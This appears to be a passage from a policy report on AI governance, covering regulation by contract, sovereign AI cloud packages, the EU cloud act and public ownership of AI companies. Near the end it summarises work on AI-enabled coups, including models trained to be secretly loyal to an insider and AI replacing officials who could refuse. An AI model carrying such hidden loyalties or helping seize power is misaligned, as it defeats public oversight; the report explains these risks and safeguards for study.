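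Tillipman thinks Congress and the courts should settle these questions. A statute would apply to every agency and every supplier, and the public could read it. For example, if Congress prohibited agencies from using AI to profile Americans in bulk without a warrant, the rule would cover Claude, ChatGPT and an open-weight model running on the government's own machines. It would also spare companies from choosing between a contract and their principles.

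Congress may take years to act or choose not to. Existing law, including the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches, applies in the meantime, but Anthropic complained that it leaves gaps. Congress would also need more information than it gets now. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, the government often hides from Congress whether its use of military AI complies with the laws of war. A ban without reporting duties might therefore be as hard to check as a contract.

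### Is regulation by contract inadequate?

Tillipman calls the current approach "regulation by contract" and considers it inadequate for domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and intelligence oversight. An agency can still reasonably use a contract to settle matters outside her claim, such as who keeps the logs or how much notice it gets of a new model. She wrote in March 2026, before the contract documents and both final rulings came out, so later events are a fair test of her argument.

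The dispute showed that control by contract can keep the rules secret from the public. The public saw parts of the 2025 agreements only after 14 months and a lawsuit, and still can't read the section on oversight. OpenAI's surveillance terms changed within days because of a public backlash, and people learned of the change from Altman's social media post. Under a statute, the government would still classify particular operations, but people would at least know the rule officials were supposed to follow.

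Anthropic's experience supports Tillipman almost completely on enforcement. The company couldn't see what the military did with Claude, so it couldn't have known whether anyone broke its rules. When Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the military had used Claude in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he didn't know. Withdrawing the model might not have worked either. The Washington Post reported that the administration would have used government powers to keep Claude until it had a replacement.

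OpenAI's arrangement could work better, because a company that runs the model in its own cloud can block a request before the model answers it. Tillipman accepts that this may be the most meaningful protection available, but asks what happens if a filter blocks something lawful. Under Hegseth's strategy, the department is to use models without policy constraints that limit lawful military applications. Altman told employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions", and hoped the government would work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes the problem worse, since the department can now cite restrictions built into a model as a reason to exclude the model's supplier.

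The dispute offers some evidence that written limits matter even when a supplier can't enforce them. The department spent months trying to remove two clauses that Anthropic had no technical way to uphold. Officials may have expected their own lawyers, or Palantir's, to insist on following them. But Hegseth may have objected mainly to the principle, so the department's effort doesn't show that the clauses ever stopped a particular operation.

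A more basic problem for regulation by contract is that the government can easily find other suppliers. One company's limit can't stop the government from doing something if another company will help it. If the department had eight possible suppliers, and each independently had a 90% chance of refusing a particular use, the chance that all eight would refuse would be 0.9⁸, or about 43%. In practice, their decisions aren't independent, because each knows that a competitor may take the work. Altman expected at least one rival, probably xAI, to tell the government, "We'll do whatever you want."

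If only one company could supply a model good enough for the military, its usage policy would amount to the private veto that Hegseth objected to. With eight suppliers, the same policy may do little more than affect which company gets the contract. Limits that usage policies place on surveillance and lethal force would therefore depend on how many companies were competitive that year, whereas a statute would apply regardless of the number of suppliers.

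## Does buying a "sovereign" AI package give a country control?

The Pentagon could drop Claude because it had eight other American suppliers. Most governments don't have that choice of suppliers at home and usually have to get a frontier model from a foreign company that must obey a foreign government. Technology companies now sell these governments "sovereign" AI packages, which promise more control over AI infrastructure, data or models.

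Meinhardt and colleagues surveyed this market for Stanford HAI in July 2026. They examined the main offers of Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, AWS and OpenAI, along with a looser selection of smaller companies. They worked from public announcements and press reports, and counted only projects that fitted the companies' own sovereignty programmes. An Nvidia data centre, for example, counted only if Nvidia or its partner called it an "AI factory", so the totals partly reflect how companies market their projects. HAI has received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and AWS, and one of the four researchers is a consultant to Google. Even so, their main conclusion is unflattering to those companies, since they found that the packages often rearrange a country's dependence rather than end it.

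### Three kinds of sovereign cloud

In the first kind, the American company owns and runs the cloud and adds software controls that keep data in a chosen region. Microsoft's version lets customers keep their encryption keys, which are needed to read the data, outside Microsoft's cloud. A customer that withdraws its key makes its stored files unreadable to Microsoft. This protects stored files better than files being processed by AI, because the machine has to decrypt a file before a model can summarise it, which exposes the text in memory while the model works. "Confidential computing" reduces this exposure by processing the text in a protected part of the hardware that the cloud company's staff can't normally see into.

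In the second kind, a local company runs the cloud on American technology and manages administrative access. In France, S3NS, a Thales company, uses Google's technology, and Bleu, a joint venture of French firms, uses Microsoft's. AWS's European Sovereign Cloud is a partial version of this. It is separate from the rest of AWS, and only EU residents operate it, but Amazon owns it through German subsidiaries. Meinhardt and colleagues consider its legal protection narrower for that reason.

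The third kind is the disconnected cloud, such as Google's air-gapped version. Local staff with security clearance manage it on the customer's premises or in another secure building. AWS has built such systems for British intelligence agencies. Many of these systems are secret, so the survey didn't map them.

### Nvidia's AI factories and OpenAI for Countries

Nvidia sells equipment rather than access. Its AI factory is a complete data centre design, with chips, networking and software. In some cases, a country can have one running in 90 days. Meinhardt and colleagues found AI factories in 25 countries, from Ecuador to Vietnam, often with the national telecoms company as Nvidia's partner. Sovereign AI reportedly brings Nvidia about $30 billion, or 14% of its revenue.

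A country with its own AI factory can run any open model on it, but it may come to rely on Nvidia's software, such as NeMo, a set of tools for training and adapting models. According to *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, NeMo's code is open, but using it in production requires a licence that starts at $4,500 per chip per year. At that price, licences for 10,000 chips would cost $45 million a year. Moving to AMD's or Intel's chips would mean rewriting a lot of code.

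OpenAI for Countries, launched in May 2025, sells access to OpenAI's own models, adapted to a country's language and public services. The survey found 18 initiatives by June 2026. About half involve Stargate, OpenAI's programme for building data centres, and six cover only education. The partner country can't inspect or change the underlying model. OpenAI presents the programme as a way to spread "democratic AI" and coordinates it with the US government. However, Stargate's first major foreign partner was the United Arab Emirates, which the research organisation Freedom House rates "not free".

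The table shows who usually controls what. Contracts differ, and some entries are inferences from how each service works.

| Package | Who owns the hardware? | Who holds the encryption keys? | Who controls updates? | Who can stop the service? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier-operated cloud | The American company | The company, or the customer if it chooses to | The American company | The American company, at once |
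| Partner-operated cloud | Usually the local partner | The partner or the customer | The American company writes them and the partner installs them | The partner, at once; the American company, slowly, by withholding updates |
| Disconnected cloud | The supplier or the customer | The customer | The supplier writes them and local staff install them | The customer, at once; the supplier, slowly, if the system is truly isolated |
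| Nvidia AI factory | Usually a local operator | The operator or its customers | The operator, using Nvidia's software | The operator; Nvidia can only withhold support and new chips |
| OpenAI for Countries | Investors or a cloud company | Depends on the contract; OpenAI keeps the weights | OpenAI | OpenAI, at once; also whoever runs the data centre |

Buyers face at least four dangers, though they often treat sovereignty as protection against a single general one: a foreign government could read their data, a foreign government could order the supplier to stop serving them, the data centre could be destroyed, or they could be unable to replace the supplier.

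### Foreign access to data

The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires a provider under US jurisdiction to hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever it keeps the data. The Act grew out of a dispute in which Microsoft argued that an American warrant didn't apply to emails it stored in Ireland, and Congress passed it while the case was before the Supreme Court. Investigators still need a warrant to read the contents of messages, and in some cases the provider can ask a court to cancel the demand.

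The tax ministry in the earlier example keeps its files in an American company's cloud, on servers in its own capital. A US prosecutor who wants one of those files serves the warrant on the company, not the ministry. The company's engineers can retrieve the file remotely, so the company controls it, and the server's location makes no difference. *Which 'AI Sovereignty' Are You Buying?* (Huynh, 2026) says the CLOUD Act's reach depends on the provider rather than on where the data is stored, and makes the same point about China's National Intelligence Law. The German outlet digital-magazin reports in *Cloud* that legal experts at the University of Cologne, advising Germany's interior ministry, also concluded that the Act covers data in EU data centres.

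The ministry can protect itself by holding the only encryption key, so that the American company can hand over only scrambled files. It can also have a French company run the cloud. The American company may then have nothing to hand over, though a French company with enough business in the United States could itself come under US jurisdiction.

### Foreign orders to suspend service

Encryption keys don't help if the supplier has to stop serving the customer. The US government can force a supplier to stop through export controls and sanctions, though not through the CLOUD Act. An export control order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo on a workshop held during that suspension, found that foreign reactions were mainly about the American "kill switch" rather than the model's dangers.

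The best-known case involving sanctions concerns the International Criminal Court. In February 2025, the United States sanctioned the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan. The Associated Press reported in May that he had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court itself. In October, the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a company owned by the German government.

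The ICC case involved one official's email, not AI or the whole court. But a package that only kept the ICC's data in the Netherlands wouldn't have saved Khan's account. Microsoft and AWS now promise to challenge in court any order to suspend their European services, which could delay a suspension but might not prevent it.

### Losing the site or the supplier

A rule that keeps data in one country can make the effects of physical damage worse. In 2026, a strike reportedly hit Amazon's cloud region in Bahrain, and data residency rules reportedly prevented some customers from moving their work elsewhere. If so, the rules that protected their data from foreign governments also kept their services offline. Ukraine faced the same problem in February 2022 and changed its law shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion to allow government data to be stored in clouds abroad. A country can limit the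 danger by keeping an encrypted copy of its data in a friendly country and deciding in advance who may activate it.

Suppliers can also leave for their own reasons. OpenAI shelved its Stargate project in the UK without any foreign government ordering it to, which Meinhardt and colleagues call a "sharp blow" to Britain's plans. Customers can reduce their exposure to suspension by keeping a second supplier, as Malaysia does by hosting both AWS and Alibaba data centres. But Huynh points out that data in those centres may be within reach of both American and Chinese law.

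### The EU's four levels

The European Commission's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would turn these distinctions into purchasing rules. Member states would assess how sensitive each public service is and choose a cloud with the right "assurance level" (Mondaq and Inside Global Tech, 2026). Digital-magazin gives the share of government data the Commission expects at each of the first three levels. Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* puts the fourth level, which includes defence, at roughly 1% of government data.

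| Level | Main requirements | Expected share | Could an American company qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The provider has an EU establishment, keeps all data in the EU and certifies itself | 70% | Yes, through a European subsidiary |
| 2 | An independent audit, conditions on staff, limits on using data to train AI, and protection from foreign shutdown | 20% | Possibly |
| 3 | EU ownership and control, with an exception for approved "associated" countries | 9% | Very difficult at present |
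| 4 | As level 3 but without the exception, plus effective control of all software and a high-level security certificate | About 1% | No |

Henna Virkkunen of the Commission said level 3 is so difficult for American companies because of the CLOUD Act, according to Agence Europe. An associated country must not be able to force providers to degrade or disrupt their services, so the exception deals with suspension as well as access to data.

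In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, Irion and Warso (2026) expect the law to preserve the status quo. About 70% of public activities would stay at level 1, and American companies could still take part in "sovereign" clouds at level 2. The levels also cover software but not hardware, so a level 4 cloud could run entirely on Nvidia's chips. These are fair criticisms if the aim is to reduce Europe's overall dependence, since three non-European companies hold more than 70% of its cloud market. But levels 3 and 4 would go much further towards protecting the most sensitive tenth of government data.

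Stricter rules would also cost more. The Commission estimates that moving systems between clouds would cost €620 million to €4 billion over three years from 2030. According to Eubelius, a public body required by a risk assessment to change clouds would have 12 months to do so where technically feasible.

In early December 2026, the Act was still a proposal that needed approval from both the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states. On November 11, the two members leading Parliament's work on it presented a draft report, which isn't Parliament's final position, as Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026) explains. They want common European standards to stop providers from seeking out whichever national label is easiest to get. They would also make private companies in critical sectors such as energy and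 transport assess their most important activities, according to techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs*. One of them, Reinier van Lanschot, warned that someone else can switch off Europe's critical systems, "today a court" (probably the ICC) and tomorrow perhaps a ministry or a hospital.

### Singapore and the United Arab Emirates

Singapore adapts open-weight models to handle Southeast Asian languages that American and Chinese developers have tended to neglect. Recent versions of its SEA-LION models build on open models from Google and Alibaba. In December 2023, the government announced S$70 million (about US$52 million) for its national language-model programme. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that Singapore still has no cutting-edge AI chips of its own and relies on both American and Chinese technology.

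The UAE has bought something much closer to a full foreign package. Under the plan for Stargate UAE, the Emirati company G42 builds a one-gigawatt data centre with Nvidia's chips, and OpenAI and Oracle operate it. The partners don't appear to have published a price. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has said a gigawatt of AI data centre capacity costs $50–60 billion, so the first 200 megawatts might cost $10–12 billion.

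That is roughly 200 times Singapore's budget, but the two sums buy different things. Singapore's money pays mainly for researchers and training, and does not cover most of the computing needed to serve millions of people. Much of the UAE's capacity will probably serve customers in other countries, who would help pay for it.

Nobody abroad can switch off a copy of SEA-LION on Singapore's own servers. But if Google and Alibaba stopped publishing weights, Singapore would have to find another base model or let SEA-LION fall behind. The UAE gets stronger models as long as OpenAI supplies them and the US government allows it. If either stopped, the UAE would lose those models but might keep the chips, which could run open models, including its own Falcon family. The UAE is therefore less exposed than a country that only leases access to ChatGPT, but it has paid a lot for that protection.

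### What oil-producing countries learned

*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares "sovereign" AI packages to the arrangements between Western oil companies and Middle Eastern governments in the twentieth century. Under the early concessions, a company got exclusive rights to the oil in a territory and paid the government royalties. In Iran, the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company calculated those royalties with complicated formulas, and arguing about the formulas kept the two sides from addressing the larger question of who should control the oil.

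Governments later negotiated joint ventures and contracts that gave them a share of production. These terms gave them much more formal power, but many couldn't examine the company's operations closely enough to use it. Nationalisation went furthest, by giving the state the wells and equipment. When Iran tried it in 1951, foreign technicians left, buyers boycotted its oil, and exports collapsed. Countries that later nationalised successfully still depended on foreign engineers, because their own workers had mostly learned to operate the foreign companies' machinery rather than design it.

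The comparison works best for skills. Nvidia says it has trained more than 100,000 AI developers in India. If they learned mainly to use Nvidia's tools, India has gained skilled workers but also another reason to keep buying from Nvidia. The paper suggests measuring how much knowledge a package transfers, for example by checking whether local staff can host and modify a model without the supplier's tools. A government could write that test into a contract before it pays.

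The paper acknowledges that oil companies came for something the host country already had, whereas AI companies bring the valuable product with them. A host country can offer land, electricity and data. Iceland, for example, gave OpenAI access to Icelandic-language data in return for help preserving the language. But other countries have land and electricity too, and a country can't easily take back its data once it has handed over a copy.

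The comparison with oil is weakest on nationalisation. Oil left in the ground for 20 years is still just as useful, but a government that seized a data centre would get chips that lose much of their value within a few years and, at best, a model that immediately starts falling behind newer ones. The economist Raymond Vernon observed in 1971 that a mining or oil company loses bargaining power once it has sunk its money into a country, because it can't take the mine away. With an AI data centre, the host country has often paid for the building and the chips, while the supplier still has the next generation to sell, so bargaining power is more likely to shift towards the supplier over time.

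### How much dependence should a country accept?

Meinhardt and colleagues advise governments to "calibrate" their dependence instead of trying to end it. Under this approach, governments would build domestic capacity where it is critical, buy from abroad where that is more efficient, and use open models to stay flexible. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen similarly argues that Europe doesn't have to develop frontier models to get the most value from them.

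One reason for domestic ownership is that foreign governments often don't see the United States as a reliable long-term partner, according to participants in the Stanford FSI workshop. A country could threaten to retaliate, for instance by withholding critical minerals, but according to the workshop memo this may work only once, because suppliers would then look for other sources. A domestic cloud company is much less exposed to American orders. It also needs customers before it can grow, so a government that always buys the best foreign service may have no domestic alternative later. Van Lanschot says European companies are asking for customers rather than subsidies.

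"Calibrate" is sensible advice, but a government also needs a rough estimate of how much to spend. If a suspension has a yearly probability *p*, lasts *D* days and costs *L* a day, a backup that prevents the whole loss is worth up to *pDL* a year. For example, suppose there is a 5% chance each year of an 18-day suspension, the length of the Fable 5 order. A backup would be worth up to €1.8 million a year to a tax ministry that would lose €2 million a day, and up to €45 million to an electricity grid that would lose €50 million a day. The ministry could probably manage with an open model on a few servers, while the grid might justify its own data centre and round-the-clock staff.

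The calculation leaves out the strongest argument for ownership, that a foreign government can gain leverage just by threatening to suspend service. A country that fears losing its AI services may give way in a trade dispute without any outage being recorded. But a backup weakens that threat too, and costs far less than a domestic frontier developer. For most public services, the case for local control is therefore stronger for the cloud and a tested backup model than for the frontier model. A cyber defence agency that needs the newest models is an exception, and most countries would have to accept some foreign dependence to supply it with them.

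## What would public ownership of AI companies, models or compute change?

A government can also own part of the AI industry instead of buying from it. "Public ownership" may mean that the state owns compute, funds its own model, holds a minority stake in a developer, holds a special share that lets it veto certain decisions, or takes over a developer completely. The table shows what each usually gives the public.

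| Form | Income | Votes in a developer | Information | Access | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public compute | User fees at most | None | How people use the machines | Yes, for approved users | Work on its own machines |
| Publicly built model | Little | None | Everything about that model | Yes | Its own service, but not downloaded copies |
| Minority stake without votes | Dividends and gains | None | What other shareholders get | None | None |
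| Share with a veto | None, unless it comes with ordinary shares | Only on listed decisions | What those decisions require | None | Only the listed decisions |
| Full nationalisation | All profits and losses | All | Everything the developer holds | Yes | The hosted service, but not released weights |

A share with a veto is often called a "golden share". The US government got one in U.S. Steel in 2025, when it let Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. The president can use it to block moves such as shifting production abroad. A similar share in an AI developer might let a state block a foreign takeover, but the state couldn't use it to make the developer build anything.

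Even full nationalisation would leave a government partly dependent on private suppliers. If it took over Anthropic, it would inherit the company's compute contracts and still be renting chips from Amazon, Google and SpaceX.

### Public compute and public models

*The Global Rise of Public AI* (Sitaraman and Parek, 2025) compares nine governments and finds four approaches. In one, "outsourced provision", the government gets AI resources from companies. For example, the pilot of the US National AI Research Resource gives researchers computing, data and models, mostly donated by companies such as AWS, OpenAI and Anthropic. Outsourced provision is quick to set up, but the public may own nothing in the end, and officials learn little about the technology.

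"Networked collaboration" means paying universities and research institutes to build capacity together. In New York's Empire AI, for example, the state provides money, scientists at the partner universities guide the technical decisions, and the computing centre is in Buffalo, where hydropower is plentiful. In "state-corporate fusion", the state works through investment funds and companies it owns or influences, as China does. With a "public option", the government builds and runs its own AI resources, which people can choose instead of private ones.

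Switzerland's Apertus model combines networked collaboration with a public option. Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released it with the national supercomputing centre in September 2025. The programme behind it has a grant of 20 million Swiss francs over four years and more than 10 million chip-hours on Alps, a public supercomputer that reportedly cost about 100 million francs. The team trained Apertus in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, using 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages. It published the weights, the code and the means of reconstructing the training data.

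*Apertus* (2025), the developers' technical report, shows the model scoring close to the best fully open models on multilingual tests. The model was well behind closed models such as GPT-5, released a month earlier. Alps has a little over 10,000 Nvidia chips, each roughly comparable to an H100, while OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025. Switzerland spent much less than a frontier developer does and got a model that is less capable than the frontier but that its hospitals and courts can inspect, alter and keep.

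Lockwood, who works on AI infrastructure, argues in *A critique of the call for public AI* that a government can't reproduce what the AI industry has built. He was responding to a 2024 Vanderbilt paper that proposed that the US government build its own AI stack. He thinks the biggest obstacle is staff, because leading experts can earn far more in industry, and he calls the idea of "more affordable mission-driven staff" absurd. He also points out that the Energy Department's supercomputers already serve the public through partnerships with private contractors, and that much of the industry's software is open for governments to use.

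He is right about a complete public stack, because no government could quickly replace TSMC's factories, and even Apertus ran on Nvidia's chips. But his criticism is weaker against public ownership of one or two layers. The Swiss universities found enough researchers to build a useful model, partly because academics could publish everything they did. Two of the four approaches in the 2025 paper are also the kinds of partnership he prefers.

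Lockwood also doubted that a major technology company would ever withhold a critical product over a political difference with the government. Anthropic came close to doing so when it refused to drop its two limits for the Pentagon, although it offered to help the military switch to another supplier.

### Why a 5% stake brings income but no control

In April 2026, OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a share in the growth that AI brings. Sam Altman had already been privately proposing a government stake to administration officials, according to Fortune (2026). By July, OpenAI was discussing a 5% stake, in talks that Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described as very preliminary. OpenAI wanted other developers to give up similar stakes, but Tom's Hardware reported that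 Google, Meta and Anthropic had given no sign that they would.

The Next Web (2026) calculated that the stake would be worth about $42.6 billion at OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion. Anthropic listed on November 19, 2026, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Chong's *‘IPO and beyond’: GIC to stay invested in Anthropic following Nasdaq debut*. A 5% stake at that valuation would be worth about $75 billion. A fund that held this stake and paid out 5% of its value each year could distribute $3.75 billion annually, or about $11 for each of some 340 million Americans.

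If the shares carry no votes, the government can't influence the company's decisions as a shareholder. Even ordinary voting shares might not give it much influence. Suppose the founders own 1% of a company through shares with 1,000 votes each, while the government owns 5% and other investors own 94% through shares with one vote each. The founders then have 1,000 of every 1,099 votes, or 91%, and the government has five, or less than 0.5%.

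Two foreign governments have made large paper gains on minority stakes in Anthropic, but the stakes did not protect their citizens' access to Fable 5. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, invested more than $4.5 billion over three funding rounds, and its stake was worth about $15 billion at the listing price. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed investor, had a paper gain of about $20 billion on its stake after the first day of trading, and it also holds shares in OpenAI and xAI, according to Gulf News' *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*. Both investors already owned part of Anthropic in June 2026, but the order that cut foreign nationals off from Fable 5 made no exception for Singaporeans or Emiratis.

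Even a small stake could affect how the government behaves. Axios points out that the US government would have a financial interest in its own decisions about whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. If delaying a model cut OpenAI's value by 10%, a 5% stake would lose about $4.3 billion.

### Senator Sanders's 50%

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, wants a much larger share. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman told Sanders he favoured public equity in AI companies but couldn't support 50%. Sanders's bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, covers companies with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI data centres, AI chips and computing equipment, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations. Apertus would fall just below the training threshold.

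Each company would issue new shares to the Treasury until the public held half. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, halving the stake of every existing owner, including employees and pension funds. The new shares would have to match the existing mix of share classes, so the public would also get half of any class of founders' shares that carries extra votes. Whenever the company issued more shares later, it would have to give the public an equal number. American Action Forum, a think tank critical of the plan, notes that the bill overrides company bylaws and the shareholder votes that a new issue normally needs.

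Half of the votes is enough to block most shareholder decisions but not to pass one alone. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders writes that the government should have equal representation on each board, block decisions that hurt citizens and push for policies that help them. The bill would in effect give the government a very large financial stake and a broad veto.

A seven-member commission would cast the votes. The president would choose its members from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, subject to Senate confirmation, and no more than four could belong to one party. Shareholders couldn't sue the commission's representatives on company boards for putting public safety or workers' welfare ahead of profit. The commission would publish its votes every quarter, and it couldn't use the fund to rescue a failing AI company.

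Sanders's office puts the fund's value at $7 trillion in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Congress could spend 5% of that, or $350 billion, each year, which is the basis for his figure of more than $1,000 per person. But payouts couldn't require the fund to sell its shares, so much of the cash would have to come from dividends. A developer that spends most of its money on compute has little left for dividends. The fund could vote for higher ones, but the company would then have less to spend on research, including safety research.

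The bill could also weaken competition. If Anthropic lost a contract worth $100 million in profit to OpenAI, the fund would lose $50 million on its Anthropic shares and gain $50 million on its OpenAI shares, so it would have no financial reason to want either company to compete harder. The commission couldn't use its votes to coordinate rivals, but the managers of both companies would know that their largest shareholder was indifferent to which of them won.

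Companies with both AI and other businesses would have to separate them within 90 days. Google would have to separate search from AI, though it could apparently keep its AI data centres and models together. Narechania and Sitaraman propose a different separation, between cloud providers and model developers.

Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, unless Congress passes it first.

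### Bostrom's alternative

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes spreading ownership across the world instead of giving it to one state. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual work. In his model, one or more companies develop AGI, and people and governments everywhere can buy shares in them. The host government regulates the companies but promises not to seize them.

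Bostrom describes a detailed version built around a single American company. Anyone could buy ordinary shares, but only citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI could buy shares with extra votes. A foreign country might own up to 20%. The company would put some of its data centres abroad so that other governments could seize them if the United States broke its promise. He thinks rival powers would be less hostile to a project they had invested in, and that existing property law would withstand pressure better than a newly invented institution.

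Bostrom's argument about fairness uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population. If they owned a nationalised project equally and nobody else owned any of it, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. He estimates 0.90–0.92 for worldwide share ownership, so open investment would be slightly less unequal.

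Both figures are extremely high, and his estimate assumes that people would own AI shares much as they own other shares. Bostrom acknowledges that people in poor countries would each have very little influence, but he thinks they would have even less under most realistic alternatives. Sanders would presumably object that the plan leaves control with the wealthy investors he wants to take it from. Others have explored giving states a direct role through an international body modelled on Intelsat, the satellite consortium that governments founded in 1964. Bostrom doubts that such a body could get agreement and funding in time.

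The promise not to expropriate is probably the weakest part of the plan. A later Congress can repeal the law, and a government that sees AI as vital to its security will be tempted to do so, though it may not need to seize anything.

### Control without ownership

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that "soft nationalization", in which the government gains control over developers that remain private, is already under way in the United States. It predicts that this will happen in stages, with the government first asking for information, then attaching conditions to training and release, and then bringing developers into military and intelligence work. A formal takeover would come only if those measures failed or after a crisis.

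The Defense Production Act of 1950 is one of the government's strongest tools. It lets the president require companies to accept government contracts and put them ahead of other work. The Biden administration used it in 2023 to make developers report safety tests and large computing clusters, and Hegseth threatened to use it to compel Anthropic. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that the Act also lets the president direct the distribution of essential supplies. The government could claim so much compute for its own project that nobody else could train a frontier model, even though the companies would remain privately owned. She adds that it's disputed whether the Act could support this, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

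Security review gives the government influence over the timing of releases. According to The Cairo Review, a 2026 executive order created a voluntary process in which developers give the government 30 days of access to a model before release. The order rejected a licensing system, under which developers would need permission. But several AI executives reportedly believe officials now expect early access, so refusing may be risky. The government can also exert influence through export controls, as it did with Fable 5, or through contract terms.

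Public ownership would cost the government much more than regulation, because the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires it to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. Courts usually base that compensation on market value. Anthropic's closing share price on its first day of trading implied a value of about $1.76 trillion, or roughly a quarter of what the federal government spends in a year. Regulation normally requires no compensation unless it goes so far that a court treats it as a taking.

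The president also needs legal authority. In 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that he had no power to do so without authorization from Congress.

Sanders's bill would avoid paying for the shares by making their transfer a tax, and courts don't usually treat taxes as takings. But in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government had to pay raisin growers for the part of their crop that it made them hand over. AI companies would probably cite *Horne* to argue that the transfer of shares is a taking rather than a tax.

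China has more power over its companies but also has reasons not to seize them. A nationalised developer might lose its best researchers or slow down, leaving China in complete control of a weaker company. The Cairo Review calls China's approach "state steering", which works through measures such as registration rules, procurement and the allocation of compute.

### When would a public owner do a better job?

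Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny used the theory of incomplete contracts to compare public and private provision of services in *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997), with prisons as their main example. A private contractor keeps what it saves, so it looks harder for savings, including those that reduce quality in ways the contract doesn't cover. A public manager has less reason to cut costs but also less reason to improve the service.

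Suppose a government wants an AI assistant to advise people on their benefits. Whoever runs it could save $1 million by ending human checks of difficult answers, which the contract doesn't mention, but the resulting bad advice would cost claimants $1.5 million. The operator could also spend $300,000 on better tests, which would make the service worth $1 million more to the public.

A contractor would end the checks because it keeps all the savings. It would also develop the tests, because it could ask for a higher price and would get $500,000 if the two sides split the gain equally. A public manager who needs approval to end the checks wouldn't get it, because the government cares about the harm to claimants. But if the government could get half the value of the tests without the manager, the two would bargain only over the other half. The manager would then get $250,000, less than the tests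 cost to develop, and so wouldn't develop them.

| | Savings | Harm to claimants | Gain from tests, after costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private contractor | $1 million | −$1.5 million | $700,000 | $200,000 |
| Public manager | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The contractor does better here, but public provision would be better if the harm exceeded $1.7 million. In general, the case for public provision is stronger when cost-cutting can do serious harm that a contract can't easily prevent, and weaker when innovation matters a great deal.

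Frontier AI has both features. Progress depends on innovation, which favours private developers, but safety is hard to specify in a contract, and a company racing its rivals may skimp on it. The theory therefore supports public control of particular uses, such as benefits decisions or safety testing, more than it supports a state-owned frontier developer. It also assumes that the government cares about quality, but a public owner can also put speed first. Hegseth's memo treated moving slowly as a greater danger than imperfect alignment.

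### Unaccountable companies and an overpowerful state

Sanders fears that a few company owners will decide how AI changes people's lives, with almost no democratic input. But Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, warns that a government that owns an AI company, buys from it and regulates it may be less willing to investigate the company or enforce competition law against it. Developers might then offer the government small stakes as "political insurance".

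The most serious version of both fears is that a small group could use AI to seize power, as Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People trying to overthrow a government have always needed help from soldiers and officials, who could refuse. If AI systems could do that work, a leader could replace the people who might refuse with systems that obey. Someone at an AI developer could also train a model to be secretly loyal to them, and the model might keep that loyalty after the military adopted it. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan, persuade and hack.

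The argument applies to heads of state as well as company executives, so nationalisation might only change who poses the threat. It could also increase the threat by putting the best models, the largest supply of compute and the army under one person. Democratic control of such a project is also far from certain. Bostrom points out that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and that Truman, then vice president, learned of it only after Roosevelt died.

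No one has yet used AI to take over a country, and the argument depends on future systems being reliable enough to replace large numbers of people. Soldiers and officials could also resist before they were replaced. But safeguards would be hard to add later, because the people who would have to accept them might already control the systems.

Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train models to refuse to help with a coup, and to let outsiders check for secret loyalties. They also want militaries to buy AI from several suppliers and to prevent any one person from commanding enough military AI to seize power. They advise governments to avoid a single centralised project unless it's necessary to reduce other risks. If the United States created one anyway, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that Congress set up a board of technical experts that could approve or reject new training runs. Under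 this proposal, staff could raise safety concerns through a representative who kept their names secret, and both staff and leaders could trigger an emergency pause.

Kalash would limit what the state could do with its shares. A separate fund would hold them, with few or no voting rights, and the ministries that buy or regulate AI would have no say in running it. Companies would get no immunity from competition or liability law, no preference in procurement and no promise of a rescue. In return for public compute, energy or research money, they could also have to provide public benefits, such as cheap computing for universities.

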